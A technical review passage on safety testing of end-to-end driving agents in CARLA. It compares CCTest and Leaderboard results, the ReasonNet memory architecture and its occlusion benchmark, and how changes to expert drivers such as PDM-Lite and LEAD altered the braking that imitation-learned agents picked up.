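| Situation | InterFuser | MILE | TransFuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
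| Merging | Unsafe in about 7% of runs | Collides at one tested distance for each starting speed | Some collisions, sometimes leaves the road | Some collisions, sometimes leaves the road |
| Changing lanes | Collides with cars up to 25 metres behind | Never changes lane | Never changes lane | Never changes lane |
| Crossing at a yield sign | Unsafe in about 66% of runs | Fails to give way to cars within about 25 metres | Fails to give way to cars within about 25 metres | Safe in only four test cases |
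| Crossing at a traffic light | Unsafe in about 7% of runs | Mostly safe | Always waits | Unsafe in every run |

Collisions during merges clustered at the distances where an agent switches from waiting to going. With the second car 7.5 metres away and the stationary one at least 40 metres ahead, InterFuser merged too close in front of the second car and was hit in 64 of 65 runs. At 10 metres, it merged safely every time. Near this boundary, identical runs could also end differently. In one case, five runs produced four outcomes: two kinds of collision, a safe wait and a safe merge.

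None of the four agents reliably gave way at yield signs. InterFuser usually failed by driving into the junction while the other car was still in it, which breaks the rule that only one vehicle may be there at a time. Most of its failures there did not involve a collision.

An agent can score well in the table and still drive badly. Three agents had no collisions in the lane-change tests because they stayed behind the parked car, even when the next lane was clear. Each traffic-light test starts as the light turns yellow. The yellow phase lasts 3 seconds, followed by 2 seconds in which all lights are red, so an agent has 5 seconds to clear the junction. InterFuser and MILE usually cleared it in time, but they did so by ignoring the light, and extra tests showed that they also drove through lights that were already red. TransFuser has a top speed of 4 m/s, so it needs at least 5 seconds to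 cross 20 metres, plus the time to reach the junction, which made waiting its only safe choice.

All four agents also failed at least one test case despite passing a harder one. When InterFuser started from a standstill with the second car 25 metres away, it merged safely if a stationary car was 40 metres ahead. When the stationary car was 240 metres ahead, one run in five ended in a collision, which lack of room can't explain.

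An earlier study ran the same tests on four modular driving systems, including Apollo and Autoware. Their overall failure rates were similar to those of the end-to-end agents. But three of the four could wait safely at a yield sign, and unlike the end-to-end agents, none tended to leave the road or abandon the assigned route.

### The same agents on the Leaderboard

The CCTest team also ran the four agents on benchmarks for CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0, with these driving scores:

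| Benchmark | InterFuser | TransFuser | MILE | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 57.6 | 49.1 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Longest6 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| NEAT | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 41.5 |
| LangAuto | 76.9 | 73.7 | 57.0 | 31.3 |

InterFuser ranked first on every benchmark, but these scores don't reflect its trouble with merging or giving way. In the benchmark runs, InterFuser, TransFuser and LMDrive had no collisions while merging, and InterFuser and LMDrive had none at junctions where they had to give way. The benchmarks contain few such encounters, and their scripts don't adjust the distances to the agent's speed.

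TransFuser ranked second although it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic. On Longest6 it caused 15 while following its lane, compared with 3 for InterFuser. Background cars caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, but the ego vehicle lost as many driving-score points for these as for its own errors. The damaged-road event occurred 404 times across the four benchmarks without an accident, as one would expect if the old script didn't affect the car's grip.

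The benchmarks exposed agents that ran red lights and stop signs, a fault that CCTest found only with extra tests. The benchmarks include many ordinary junctions where the right decision is easy, while CCTest concentrates on close calls. InterFuser also behaved differently at red lights under the two methods. On benchmark routes it often stopped far short of the junction and waited through several cycles, but in CCTest it drove straight through. This may be because CCTest starts the car within 2 metres of the junction, where an agent that normally stops early would rarely be.

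### Was the crash avoidable?

A crash that no driver could have avoided is poor evidence that the agent drives badly. Some crashes with the Leaderboard's scripted pedestrians and cyclists may be of this kind, because they can run into the side of the ego vehicle. In these events MILE had accidents nearly half the time on three of the benchmarks, while the other agents usually stayed below 10 percent, so most of MILE's accidents were avoidable, at least by a car driving differently. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone was at fault in the remaining few percent.

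KING's check answers the objection only in part. If the expert drives through safely, the collision was avoidable, but the expert avoided it by forecasting the other cars' movements from privileged information. A driver relying on cameras might have had no reason to brake until it was too late. The expert may also have reached the junction at a different moment and never faced the emergency. The filter may also discard some hard but solvable cases, because a crash by the expert shows only that one program failed.

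CCTest gives a firmer answer, at least for waiting, because the ego vehicle starts with enough room to stop, judging by the same agent's measured stopping distance. The case for going first is weaker because, when routes merge, the second car must brake for a vehicle that has just entered its lane, which is harder than stopping for an obstacle that was in view from the start.

Because CCTest fits each test to the agent's own abilities, it doesn't penalise poor braking. An agent that needs 10 metres to stop from 4 m/s would start 10 metres from the junction. CCTest therefore measures whether an agent makes safe decisions within its limits, but gives little evidence of whether those limits are acceptable on a road.

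CCTest keeps its tests fair by leaving out people who break the rules. This excludes pedestrians who run out from behind a van and drivers who ignore a red light, although such events are among the main reasons for adversarial testing. KING lets other cars drive badly in any way, as long as they stay on the road and don't hit one another. Its scenarios are closer to these events, but there is more doubt about whether each crash is a fair test of the agent.

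*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of generating dangerous scenarios in CARLA. Before any selection, an algorithm that optimises other road users' paths under explicit constraints caused collisions in 73.4 percent of its scenarios, the highest rate. A grid search over the settings of hand-written scenarios reached 67.0 percent, and its scenarios transferred best to other agents. Hand-written events can therefore remain useful if a program chooses their distances and speeds.

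SafeBench's selection rule worsens the problem of unavoidable crashes. Xu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least two of four test agents collided, and an unavoidable crash always passes that filter. All the agents they tested were trained by reinforcement learning, none by imitation. The four used for selection received only four numbers as input, including a signal for a vehicle in front, so they could not detect a car approaching from the side. Their collision rates are weak evidence about agents with cameras and LiDAR.

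The objection can also go too far, because some drivers can reduce the harm more than others in a crash that none of them could prevent. In the earlier stopping-distance example, prompt braking from 50 km/h couldn't prevent the collision but cut the impact speed to 32 km/h, which can decide whether the pedestrian survives. KING and CCTest both record only that a collision happened, and CARLA's driving score deducts the same amount whatever the impact speed.

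## ReasonNet (2023) and a benchmark of hidden road users

When a pedestrian runs out from behind a van, it is fairer to blame the driver if there was an earlier sign of the pedestrian. The driver may have seen the pedestrian on the sidewalk a few seconds earlier, before the van blocked the view. Or a car further ahead, whose driver can see behind the van, may have braked for no visible reason. An agent needs memory to use the first clue, and some understanding of why other drivers brake to use the second.

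In *People as Sensors* (2017), Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues based a method on the second clue. They recorded how people in a driving simulator behaved around pedestrians, modelled that behaviour, and used other drivers' actions to fill in parts of a map that were hidden from the ego vehicle.

An invented example shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose a hidden pedestrian is present 1 percent of the time. The car ahead brakes hard in 90 percent of those cases, and in 2 percent of the others for unrelated reasons. Once it brakes, the probability of a pedestrian is

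$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.31$$

There is about a one-in-three chance that someone is there, which is ample reason to slow down. If a car in the next lane brakes too, and the two drivers react independently, the probability rises to 95 percent. Real drivers also brake because their neighbours do, so the true figure would be lower. One driver's behaviour can be ambiguous, because the same driving may fit either dense traffic or an open road. Itkina, Mun and colleagues therefore combined evidence from several drivers in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021).

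An agent could instead ignore the clues and treat every hidden space as occupied. Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026) object in *What's Hidden Matters* that this makes cars needlessly defensive and can bring them to a standstill in dense traffic.

### Four situations, each with a clue

ReasonNet is a CARLA agent from largely the same team as InterFuser. To test it, Shao, Wang and colleagues built the Drive in Occlusion Sim (DOS) benchmark, which has four situations with 25 cases each. The cases differ in their roads and background traffic.

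| Situation | What happens | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | A pedestrian on the sidewalk disappears behind parked cars, then steps out between them | The pedestrian was visible earlier |
| Sudden brake | A pedestrian steps out in front of the cars ahead, out of the ego vehicle's sight | The cars ahead brake |
| Left turn | The ego vehicle turns across oncoming traffic while a truck hides some of it on and off | The oncoming car was visible earlier |
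| Red-light infraction | The ego vehicle follows trucks over a junction, and they hide a car that runs a red light from the left | The trucks brake |

CARLA's own hidden-pedestrian script has no such clue, because an object hides the pedestrian until the last moment. AutoCastSim, an earlier benchmark of hidden road users, had only three scenarios, hid only vehicles, and placed the obstructions without regard to clues.

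Two of the DOS situations may be easier than they look. If the braking car or truck is directly in front of the ego vehicle, an agent can succeed by keeping its distance and stopping when it stops. The agent has to infer a hidden danger only if its own lane still looks clear, for instance when the braking vehicle is in the next lane. The published descriptions do not specify which lane the braking vehicle is in.

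### How ReasonNet remembers

ReasonNet combines data from four cameras and LiDAR into a map of features seen from above. The map has 50 by 50 one-metre squares and reaches 30 metres ahead, 20 metres behind and 25 metres to each side. It covers a much larger area than InterFuser's map, so ReasonNet can detect crossing cars earlier.

The agent stores a copy of this map at every second frame. To use a stored copy, it compares each square of the current map with all 2,500 squares of the old one and averages the old features, giving similar squares more weight. If a car has moved three metres since then, its current square should match the square three metres back, which links the two sightings. A recurrent network then merges the results from all the stored maps. (The formula printed in *ReasonNet* would give the least similar squares the most weight. This is presumably a slip, since the paper's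 pictures show the matching working correctly.)

The short-term memory holds four complete maps, which cover only the last 0.8 seconds at the training data's ten frames per second. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second takes three seconds to pass a parked car 4.5 metres long, so the short-term memory no longer contains them by the time they step out.

The long-term memory covers longer gaps by keeping only some squares from each map that drops out of the short-term memory. It keeps the squares that probably contain an object and those the network has used most. Objects occupy about 7 percent of the map, or 175 squares. The long-term memory has room for two full maps, so if it stored only objects, it could hold those from about 28 old maps, or nearly six seconds.

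### How it relates road users to one another

The relational module builds a graph in which each square that probably contains an object is a node, and further nodes describe the surroundings more coarsely. A graph attention network then updates every node with a weighted mix of the other nodes' features. For example, if two trucks brake together near a junction, their nodes can influence what the network predicts for the space in front of them.

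A decoder uses the updated graph to predict four occupancy maps, half a second apart, which give the probability that each square will be occupied. A hidden pedestrian can show up in these maps as a raised probability where the sensors detect nothing. The car makes an emergency stop if its outline overlaps an area that is likely to be occupied, or if its planned path crosses a detected object.

An additional training loss ties the path to the occupancy maps:

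$$\mathcal{L}_{cons} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{4} \bar{O}_t - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{4} \lVert \mathbf{w}_t \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $\bar{O}_t$ is the average occupancy probability of the squares the car would cover at step $t$, $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the waypoint, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The first term discourages paths through occupied squares. The second rewards waypoints further away, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by keeping the car almost still.

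### Removing one part at a time

The table shows success rates in percent on the DOS test cases, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Parked cars | Sudden brake | Left turn | Red-light infraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63 | 73 | 80 | 70 | 71.5 |
| No consistency loss | 60 | 72 | 77 | 68 | 69.3 |
| Long-term memory filled at random | 33 | 55 | 42 | 53 | 45.8 |
| Short-term memory only, four maps | 32 | 58 | 40 | 55 | 46.3 |
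| Short-term memory only, two maps | 28 | 48 | 38 | 52 | 41.5 |
| Short-term memory only, one map | 30 | 38 | 32 | 32 | 33.0 |
| No memory | 22 | 28 | 26 | 25 | 25.3 |
| No relational module | 28 | 34 | 29 | 27 | 29.5 |

Removing long-term memory lowers the average most in the two situations where the agent must remember somebody it saw earlier. For these, parked cars and left turn, the average falls from 71.5 to 36 percent. In the other two, where the clue is other vehicles' braking, it falls only to 56.5 percent. Filling the long-term memory at random gives almost the same results as having none, so the benefit comes from keeping the squares with road users in them.

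Storing two past maps instead of one raises the success rate from 32 to 52 percent in the red-light situation and from 38 to 48 percent in the sudden-brake situation, but does not change it for parked cars. This is probably because the current map and one past map show how far a vehicle has moved, but a third map is needed to show that it is slowing down.

The relational module's contribution is harder to judge. If it mainly helped the agent interpret other drivers' reactions, removing it should hurt most in the two situations with braking vehicles, but success drops to around 30 percent in all four. The module also produces the occupancy maps, so removing it takes away the forecast of where road users will be and one of the triggers for an emergency stop. The drop from 71.5 to 29.5 percent therefore shows the combined value of these functions, but little about how much the agent infers from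 other cars' behaviour.

The memory matters much less on ordinary routes. Removing it lowers the driving score on Town05 Long only from 73.2 to 66.7, partly because few events there depend on it. ReasonNet ranked first on the sensor track of CARLA's public leaderboard in November 2022, with a driving score of 79.95, about 4 points ahead of InterFuser.

### Five training cases per situation

ReasonNet's agents trained on five of the 25 cases in each situation, and the team tested them on the other 20. The agents had therefore seen each kind of event before the test, probably in the same town, since the public route files are all labelled Town05. The rest of the ablation agents' training data came from other towns.

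This limits what readers can conclude from the 71.5 percent, because an agent might have learned shortcuts, such as expecting a pedestrian beside any row of parked cars. *ReasonNet* has no results for an agent trained without the five cases, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The comparison between versions is more convincing. The version without memory could also have learned to slow down beside parked cars, yet it passed only 22 percent of those cases, so a shortcut based on a single view of the scene can't explain the 41-point gap. Memory also makes the expert easier to copy. The expert can react to a pedestrian who is no longer visible to the cameras, and an agent that remembers the pedestrian can connect that reaction to something in its own input.

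Twenty test cases are too few to measure small differences reliably. If an agent's true success rate is 70 percent, the choice of cases alone gives a standard error of about 10 points, and repeating runs on the same cases does not remove it. Removing the consistency loss lowers the result by two points, which is well within that error.

### ReasonPlan takes the test without preparation

*ReasonPlan* (2025) tested six agents on DOS, none of them trained on it. ReasonPlan itself is a small language model with half a billion parameters that takes in six camera images. It writes a short description of the road, the traffic signs and the most important obstacles, chooses an action such as braking, and then writes its waypoints as text. It trained on about 203,000 examples from Bench2Drive and, during training, also had to predict features of the front camera's view three seconds later.

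These are driving scores, so they can't be compared directly with ReasonNet's success rates:

| Agent | Parked cars | Sudden brake | Left turn | Red-light infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonPlan | 67.8 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| UniAD-Base | 66.0 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| LMDrive | 64.0 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| VAD | 58.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| UniAD-Tiny | 50.0 | 69.7 | 49.8 | 62.2 |
| MomAD | 53.9 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 55.1 |

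ReasonPlan leads in every situation, but its lead is large only in sudden brake. Its four scores average 79.5, although the paper reports 78.02. Its weakest result is for parked cars, where it completed 99.8 percent of the distance with an infraction score of 0.68. If every run with an infraction had exactly one pedestrian collision and no other infractions, that score would mean a collision in 64 percent of runs and a success rate of about 36 percent. ReasonNet's success rate was 63 percent. Under the same assumption, ReasonPlan's infraction score of 0.92 in sudden brake would mean a collision in roughly one run out of six.

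This pattern makes sense because ReasonPlan receives the ego vehicle's recent path but only the current camera images, so it has no record of a pedestrian who has disappeared behind a car. Yet UniAD, which carries over visual information from earlier frames, scores no better on parked cars.

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why memory alone isn't enough. Standard training labels for nuScenes leave out road users that the LiDAR and radar can't detect at that moment, so a network learns to drop them. SparseDrive, a planner that already passes information from frame to frame, scored 0 on a 0-to-1 measure of detecting fully hidden road users. Adding a dedicated memory stage left the score at 0. Adding labels for hidden road users instead raised it to 0.021, and adding both raised it to 0.126. The complete BeyondSight system reached 0.249.

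Papais and colleagues tested plans against recordings, without using the plans to drive a car. Their extra labels also assume that people keep moving smoothly while out of sight, and exclude sudden stops and turns. BeyondSight's memory may therefore misplace a pedestrian who turns to step out between two parked cars.

ReasonPlan's written descriptions are also weak evidence that it understood the danger. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models that reason in words, using pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle was present. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58 percent of scenes at familiar sites and 65 percent at new ones. Hidden road users are even harder to handle. Chahe and colleagues asked vision-language models to identify the hidden road user most important to the car's plan, along with details such as the visible clue and the object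 blocking the view. The best model without special training averaged 44 percent accuracy.

### Did the agents infer the danger or just drive cautiously?

Every DOS case contains a danger, so an agent would do well without noticing any of the clues if it slowed down whenever something blocked its view and still finished the route.

ReasonPlan completed between 91 and nearly 100 percent of the distance in each situation, so getting stuck does not explain its lead. MomAD's result in the red-light situation is an example of getting stuck, with a perfect infraction score of 1.00 but only 55 percent of the distance completed.

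Slower driving is harder to rule out, since neither *ReasonNet* nor *ReasonPlan* reports speeds on DOS. On Bench2Drive, ReasonPlan had the highest speed relative to nearby traffic of all the agents in its comparison, so it is not slow in general, but it may still slow down near obstructions. In one example with parked cars, it slowed early and stopped when a pedestrian appeared, while the other agents crashed. It may have slowed only because of the parked cars. Some language models also often choose to slow down by default, as *ReGen* (2025) found with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier.

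ReasonNet's settings limit it to 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), a speed from which a car can stop in about 8 metres by the earlier formula. The limit makes the test easier, but it doesn't explain the differences between versions unless the full system also learned to drive more slowly. There is a hint of this on Town05 Long, where the full system had fewer collisions than the version without memory (0.11 per kilometre instead of 0.18) but got stuck more often (0.07 times instead of 0.03).

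A control run with the same obstruction and nobody behind it would help settle the question. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, using 200 pairs of scenes. In one scene of each pair, a pedestrian emerged from behind a vehicle 1.1 to 2 seconds before a possible collision. The other scene had the same vehicle but no pedestrian. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for the paths planned by two planners, LAW and ReCogDrive.

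| Planner | No collision | Slowed beforehand | Braked after pedestrian appeared | Progress with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAW, original | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.113 |
| ReCogDrive, original | 0.390 | 0.297 | 0.045 | 0.884 |
| ReCogDrive, retrained on both kinds of scene | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.185 | 0.733 |
| ReCogDrive, retrained without the control scenes | 0.944 | 0.497 | 0.035 | 0.224 |

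The original LAW had the best collision record in the table, but it hardly moved whether or not a pedestrian was there. ReCogDrive retrained without the control scenes had a similar fault. The version trained on both kinds of scene kept most of its progress. Its gain came mainly from slowing down before the pedestrian appeared, and it still reacted weakly afterwards.

That early slowing was caution, because nothing in these scenes indicated that a pedestrian was there. The expert that provided the training examples slowed down at the vehicle in both scenes of a pair. Such caution can still be useful. After further training in which its own plans moved the simulated car, ReCogDrive got past the pedestrian safely in 86 percent of runs, up from 15 percent, and made more progress when nobody was there.

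Other training data can slow planners down more. *OnCue* (2026) trained planners on generated scenes with hidden road users. After this training, one of them, LatentDriver, covered 41 metres in eight seconds when no road user was hidden, compared with 53 metres after training on recorded driving alone. It was at fault in 3.4 percent of test encounters, up from 2.5 percent, so driving more slowly did not make it safer by that measure.

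## TransFuser++ and LEAD: learning from an expert that sees hidden pedestrians

An expert program in CARLA reads pedestrians' positions from the simulator, so it can slow down early for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van and avoid a collision. A network that copies the expert has to reproduce this braking from camera images that show only the van, so the knowledge that improves the expert's driving can also make that driving harder to learn.

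Most of the evidence comes from one family of agents, developed by overlapping teams in Tübingen. TransFuser++ appeared in 2023, and its team changed how the expert brakes in 2024. LEAD, a new expert built around what the learner can see, followed in December 2025.

### Slowing down by accident

Jaeger and colleagues designed TransFuser++ after finding that the original TransFuser was safe partly because of its uncertainty about how fast to drive. Their expert had only four target speeds: 29 km/h normally, 18 in junctions, 7 near pedestrians, and 0. But the TransFuser they trained on the expert's driving used the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

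Suppose the expert drives on at 8 m/s in half of the training frames that resemble some scene and stops in the other half. If the network predicts 8 m/s, its error is 0 half the time and 8 the other half, or 4 on average. Predicting 0 or any speed in between gives the same average error. The waypoint loss adds up absolute differences, so it doesn't push the network toward either option.

In one example from Jaeger and colleagues, a cyclist cut into the car's path at a junction. The agent had already slowed because its prediction of what would happen was uncertain, and it stopped in time. To measure this effect, they replaced the waypoints with two separate outputs, a path and a probability for each of the four target speeds.

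| Output | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 | 0.70 |
| Path and most likely speed | 40 | 1.25 |
| Path and probability-weighted average speed | 50 | 0.83 |

When the agent always targeted the most likely speed, it hit almost 80 percent more vehicles. Averaging the predicted speeds, weighted by their probabilities, removed most of that increase. If the network gives 8 m/s a probability of 60 percent and stopping 40 percent, the car aims for 4.8 m/s, which shortens its stopping distance while it gets a better view. The controller brakes fully if the probability of stopping exceeds a threshold, normally 50 percent.

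TransFuser++ uses this weighted average. Its inputs are one camera image 110 degrees wide, a LiDAR map reaching 32 metres in every direction, the car's speed and the next target point on the route. The camera covers 55 degrees to each side, so it would miss the red-light runner in the earlier example, who stays at 59 degrees. The LiDAR would detect that car about two seconds before the collision. The network keeps its features in an 8 by 8 grid, and a transformer decoder reads the grid with ten queries for the path and one for the speed.

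The training data also include images from a second camera, shifted sideways by up to a metre and turned by up to 5 degrees, to show the network what the road looks like after a steering error. With these images, collisions with static objects fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre in an intermediate version of the agent. These images include no similar examples of speed errors, such as frames in which the car approaches a pedestrian faster than the expert would have.

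### How PDM-Lite drives

The 2023 expert could not handle the new events in Leaderboard 2.0, so Zimmerlin and colleagues collected their data with PDM-Lite, an open-source program that can. It works as follows:

1. It plans a path with a point every 10 centimetres. Where an obstacle blocks the lane, it shifts a short stretch of the path into the next lane.
2. It forecasts other road users for two seconds, assuming that drivers hold their current controls and pedestrians keep their speed.
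3. It calculates a safe speed for each thing ahead on its path, such as a car, a pedestrian or a red light, and takes the lowest.
4. It simulates its own motion at that speed. If its box would overlap another road user's, it sets the target speed to zero.
5. It steers towards a point on the path and sets the throttle or brake to reach the target speed.

For the third step, PDM-Lite uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic research. The model slows the car as the gap ahead shrinks towards a desired gap. For a stationary obstacle, the desired gap is

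$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v^2}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $s_0$ a minimum distance, $T$ a time margin, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable deceleration.

PDM-Lite had a driving score of 99 on 400 short routes in Town13, each with one event. Despite this score, it had a bug, which Julian Zimmerlin describes in his master's thesis, *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2024). When PDM-Lite predicted a collision, it set the target speed to zero. In the next frame, it found no collision because it assumed the speed would stay at zero, so it restored the old speed.

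The expert braked in every second frame, which was enough to stop its car. But this gave the network opposite labels for nearly identical images, so it learned to predict a moderate speed between them. The averaging that had helped the 2023 agent now weakened emergency stops. Fixing the bug did not change the expert's scores, but it was critical for the agents that learned from the expert.

### The same expert, braking later

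Even after the fix, agents did not brake firmly for pedestrians, red lights or stop signs. Videos showed that this was because the expert, PDM-Lite, slowed early and approached hazards gradually. It began slowing for a pedestrian who was still behind a parked vehicle. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the driver model so that the expert kept its speed for longer, braked sharply and stopped about 4 metres from a pedestrian who was by then in view.

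The change cut the time margin for pedestrians from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds and altered both acceleration settings. By the formula above, the desired gap at 30 km/h fell from 10.5 to 8.5 metres. PDM-Lite also began using the speed that the model would reach 0.05 seconds later, rather than one second later. At 30 km/h a car covers 8 metres in a second, so this shorter lookahead probably delayed braking more than the smaller gap did.

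Zimmerlin and colleagues report that agents trained on the new data hit pedestrians about four times less often, while the expert's own rate of pedestrian collisions did not change. The thesis gives a smaller improvement:

| Result on the short Town13 routes | Default expert's data | Adjusted expert's data |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| Pedestrians hit per km | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Vehicles hit per km | 2.16 | 1.69 |
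| Static objects hit per km | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Red lights run per km | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Pedestrian collisions fell by 35 percent here rather than 75 percent, and neither document explains the difference. A larger version of the agent, also trained on the adjusted data, hit 0.07 pedestrians per kilometre. That would be about a fourfold drop from 0.31, but the paper does not specify which agents it compared. In the thesis, every agent trained on the adjusted data hit between 0.04 and 0.21 pedestrians per kilometre. The default data therefore gave the worst result, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

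The expert's normal speed was also lower in the new data, at 72 percent of the speed limit instead of 80. Zimmerlin considers this a minor influence, but it could have contributed. Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers the speed from 40 to 36 km/h and shortens the stopping distance by about 2 metres, according to the earlier formula.

### What the expert and the learner each see

An invented example shows how an expert that brakes earlier can teach an agent to brake worse. A car approaches a parked van at 8 m/s, and a pedestrian behind the van becomes visible when the car is 10 metres away. The two right-hand columns show what each expert does.

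| Distance to pedestrian | Camera image | Default expert | Adjusted expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | Parked van | Starts to slow down | Keeps driving at 8 m/s |
| 16 m | Parked van | Drives at 5 m/s | Keeps driving at 8 m/s |
| 10 m | Pedestrian beside the van | Drives at 3 m/s | Starts to brake hard from 8 m/s |
| 4 m | Pedestrian in the lane | Has stopped | Has stopped |

In the first two rows, the learner cannot distinguish this van from one with nobody behind it. The best it can do is predict the expert's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look the same:

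$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)$$

Here $o$ is what the learner's sensors show, $s$ is the full situation, and $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in that situation. If one van in ten hides a pedestrian, the learner assigns a 10 percent probability to slowing down and drives on at nearly full speed.

The pedestrian appears at 10 metres, when the learner is still driving at almost 8 m/s. In the default expert's data, a car this close to a pedestrian had already slowed to 3 m/s, so the learner has no example of a fast car braking for somebody who has just appeared. The adjusted expert provides such examples, with the reason for braking visible in the image.

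Early braking doesn't always cause this problem. The 2023 expert slowed to 2 m/s whenever a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead, yet the TransFuser++ trained on its data hit no pedestrians on Longest6. Many of those pedestrians may have been in plain view, so the network could learn to brake for them. The agent's low top speed also left it more room to stop when it reacted late.

### A pedestrian in the headlights

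The adjusted expert still had access to everyone's position. It braked later, which in daylight was usually after a pedestrian had become visible, but the program never checked whether the cameras could see the pedestrian. At night, the expert could therefore still brake for someone who was close but almost invisible.

The agent in the night-time collision described earlier was trained on the adjusted data, which probably still lacked examples of a pedestrian suddenly appearing in the headlights. The event, in which a pedestrian crosses while the ego vehicle turns through traffic, was one of the hardest for TransFuser++. Nine trained agents averaged a driving score of 65.1 on it, compared with about 85 across all events.

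Zimmerlin suggests using DAgger to record the expert's response when the headlights reveal the pedestrian, but did not test this. It would add the missing example without making the expert drive badly, though the response might come too late to prevent that crash.

### Which frames count

TransFuser++ had also been giving braking too little weight during training. Its loss multiplied the error for each speed class by

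$$w_c = \frac{N}{C\,N_c}$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $C$ the number of classes and $N_c$ the number of frames in class $c$. Common speeds therefore counted less. The weight was 0.29 for a target speed of zero and 4.43 for 50 km/h, so a frame of braking for a pedestrian counted about a fifteenth as much as a frame of cruising at 50 km/h.

Frames with a target speed of zero were common mainly because cars wait a long time at red lights. Their weight of 0.29 implies that they made up about 43 percent of all frames. The same reduced weight applied to the few frames in which the expert made an emergency stop.

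Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the old weights let the network ignore short braking phases with little penalty. The traffic-rule results support this, since red-light violations fell from 0.24 to 0.13 per kilometre and stop-sign violations from 0.12 to 0.04. Pedestrian collisions did not improve, going from 0.18 to 0.20.

The team also tried selecting frames by whether the expert's behaviour changed, an idea similar to the keyframe weighting of 2021. They kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or the direction of the path by more than half a degree, along with 14 percent of the others. This halved the dataset, and the driving score was 83.7 instead of 84.8, a difference within the usual variation between runs. The result suggests that the agent learned very little from about half of the recorded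 driving.

### LEAD: an expert limited to what the learner can see

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) addresses three differences between the expert, PDM-Lite, and the learner. The expert sees road users that the cameras miss, knows every road user's exact speed, and has the complete route, while the learner receives only one distant target point. *LEAD* changes the expert to reduce the first two differences and the network to reduce the third.

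The main changes to the expert, as Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues describe them in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, were these:

| Situation | PDM-Lite | LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Brakes when it forecasts a collision | Stops when enough pixels of a moving pedestrian are visible |
| Turning across traffic | Relies on exact speeds | Doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles' boxes, so distance matters more |
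| Emergency vehicle | Often slows slightly to let it pass | Stops fully once the vehicle is clearly detectable |
| Traffic light | Sometimes stops too close to see it | Stops further back and reacts only to lights in view |
| Darkness, rain or fog | Keeps its usual speed | Drives more slowly |
| Parked cars or an obstructed junction | Keeps its usual speed | Drives slightly more slowly |
| Top speed in city junctions | 64 km/h | 25 km/h |

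LEAD also limits its speed to that of nearby traffic, since the learner receives no speed limit and sees signs only now and then.

LEAD sometimes brakes later than PDM-Lite, but it often stops earlier for a visible pedestrian because it doesn't wait for a forecast of a collision. The 2024 adjustment and LEAD are both meant to make the expert brake when the reason for braking is visible in the learner's images.

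The third difference concerned steering. TransFuser++ fed the target point into a small recurrent network at the last step of path planning, where it could outweigh everything the agent had perceived. If the point lay in the next lane, the car sometimes steered straight for it and ignored the traffic there. Nguyen and colleagues removed the recurrent network and gave the target point to the decoder together with the scene features. They also supplied the previous, current and next target points instead of only one.

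The resulting agent is TransFuser v6. The table shows its driving scores as the team added each group of changes. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each, while Bench2Drive, covered in the next section, uses much shorter routes.

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ with PDM-Lite's data | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| LEAD's data instead | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| New handling of target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
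| Radar added | 42.6 | 90.0 |
| Larger, more varied dataset | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| Retuned controller | 57.7 | 94.7 |
| Larger image network | 62.9 | 95.3 |

The second row is the most direct test of the teacher's effect. With the same network and amount of data, the agent gained 11.5 points on Longest6 v2, even though LEAD and PDM-Lite both have a driving score of 73 there. On Bench2Drive, where LEAD scores 96.8 and PDM-Lite 97.0, the agent gained only 1.4 points. Small improvements in how the agent handles each event may matter more on long routes, where the penalties for several infractions multiply.

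Nguyen and colleagues changed many parts of the expert at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing how it handles pedestrians hidden by parked cars. Some of the gain may come from slower driving in junctions.

Earlier evidence also complicates the claim about uncertainty. In 2024, Zimmerlin tried the opposite remedy by giving TransFuser++ the true speeds of other road users. Pedestrian collisions fell to 0.04 per kilometre, but vehicle collisions rose from 1.69 to 1.94 and the driving score dropped by 2 points. Either the network was hitting vehicles mainly for reasons other than not knowing their speeds, or it could not make good use of the information.

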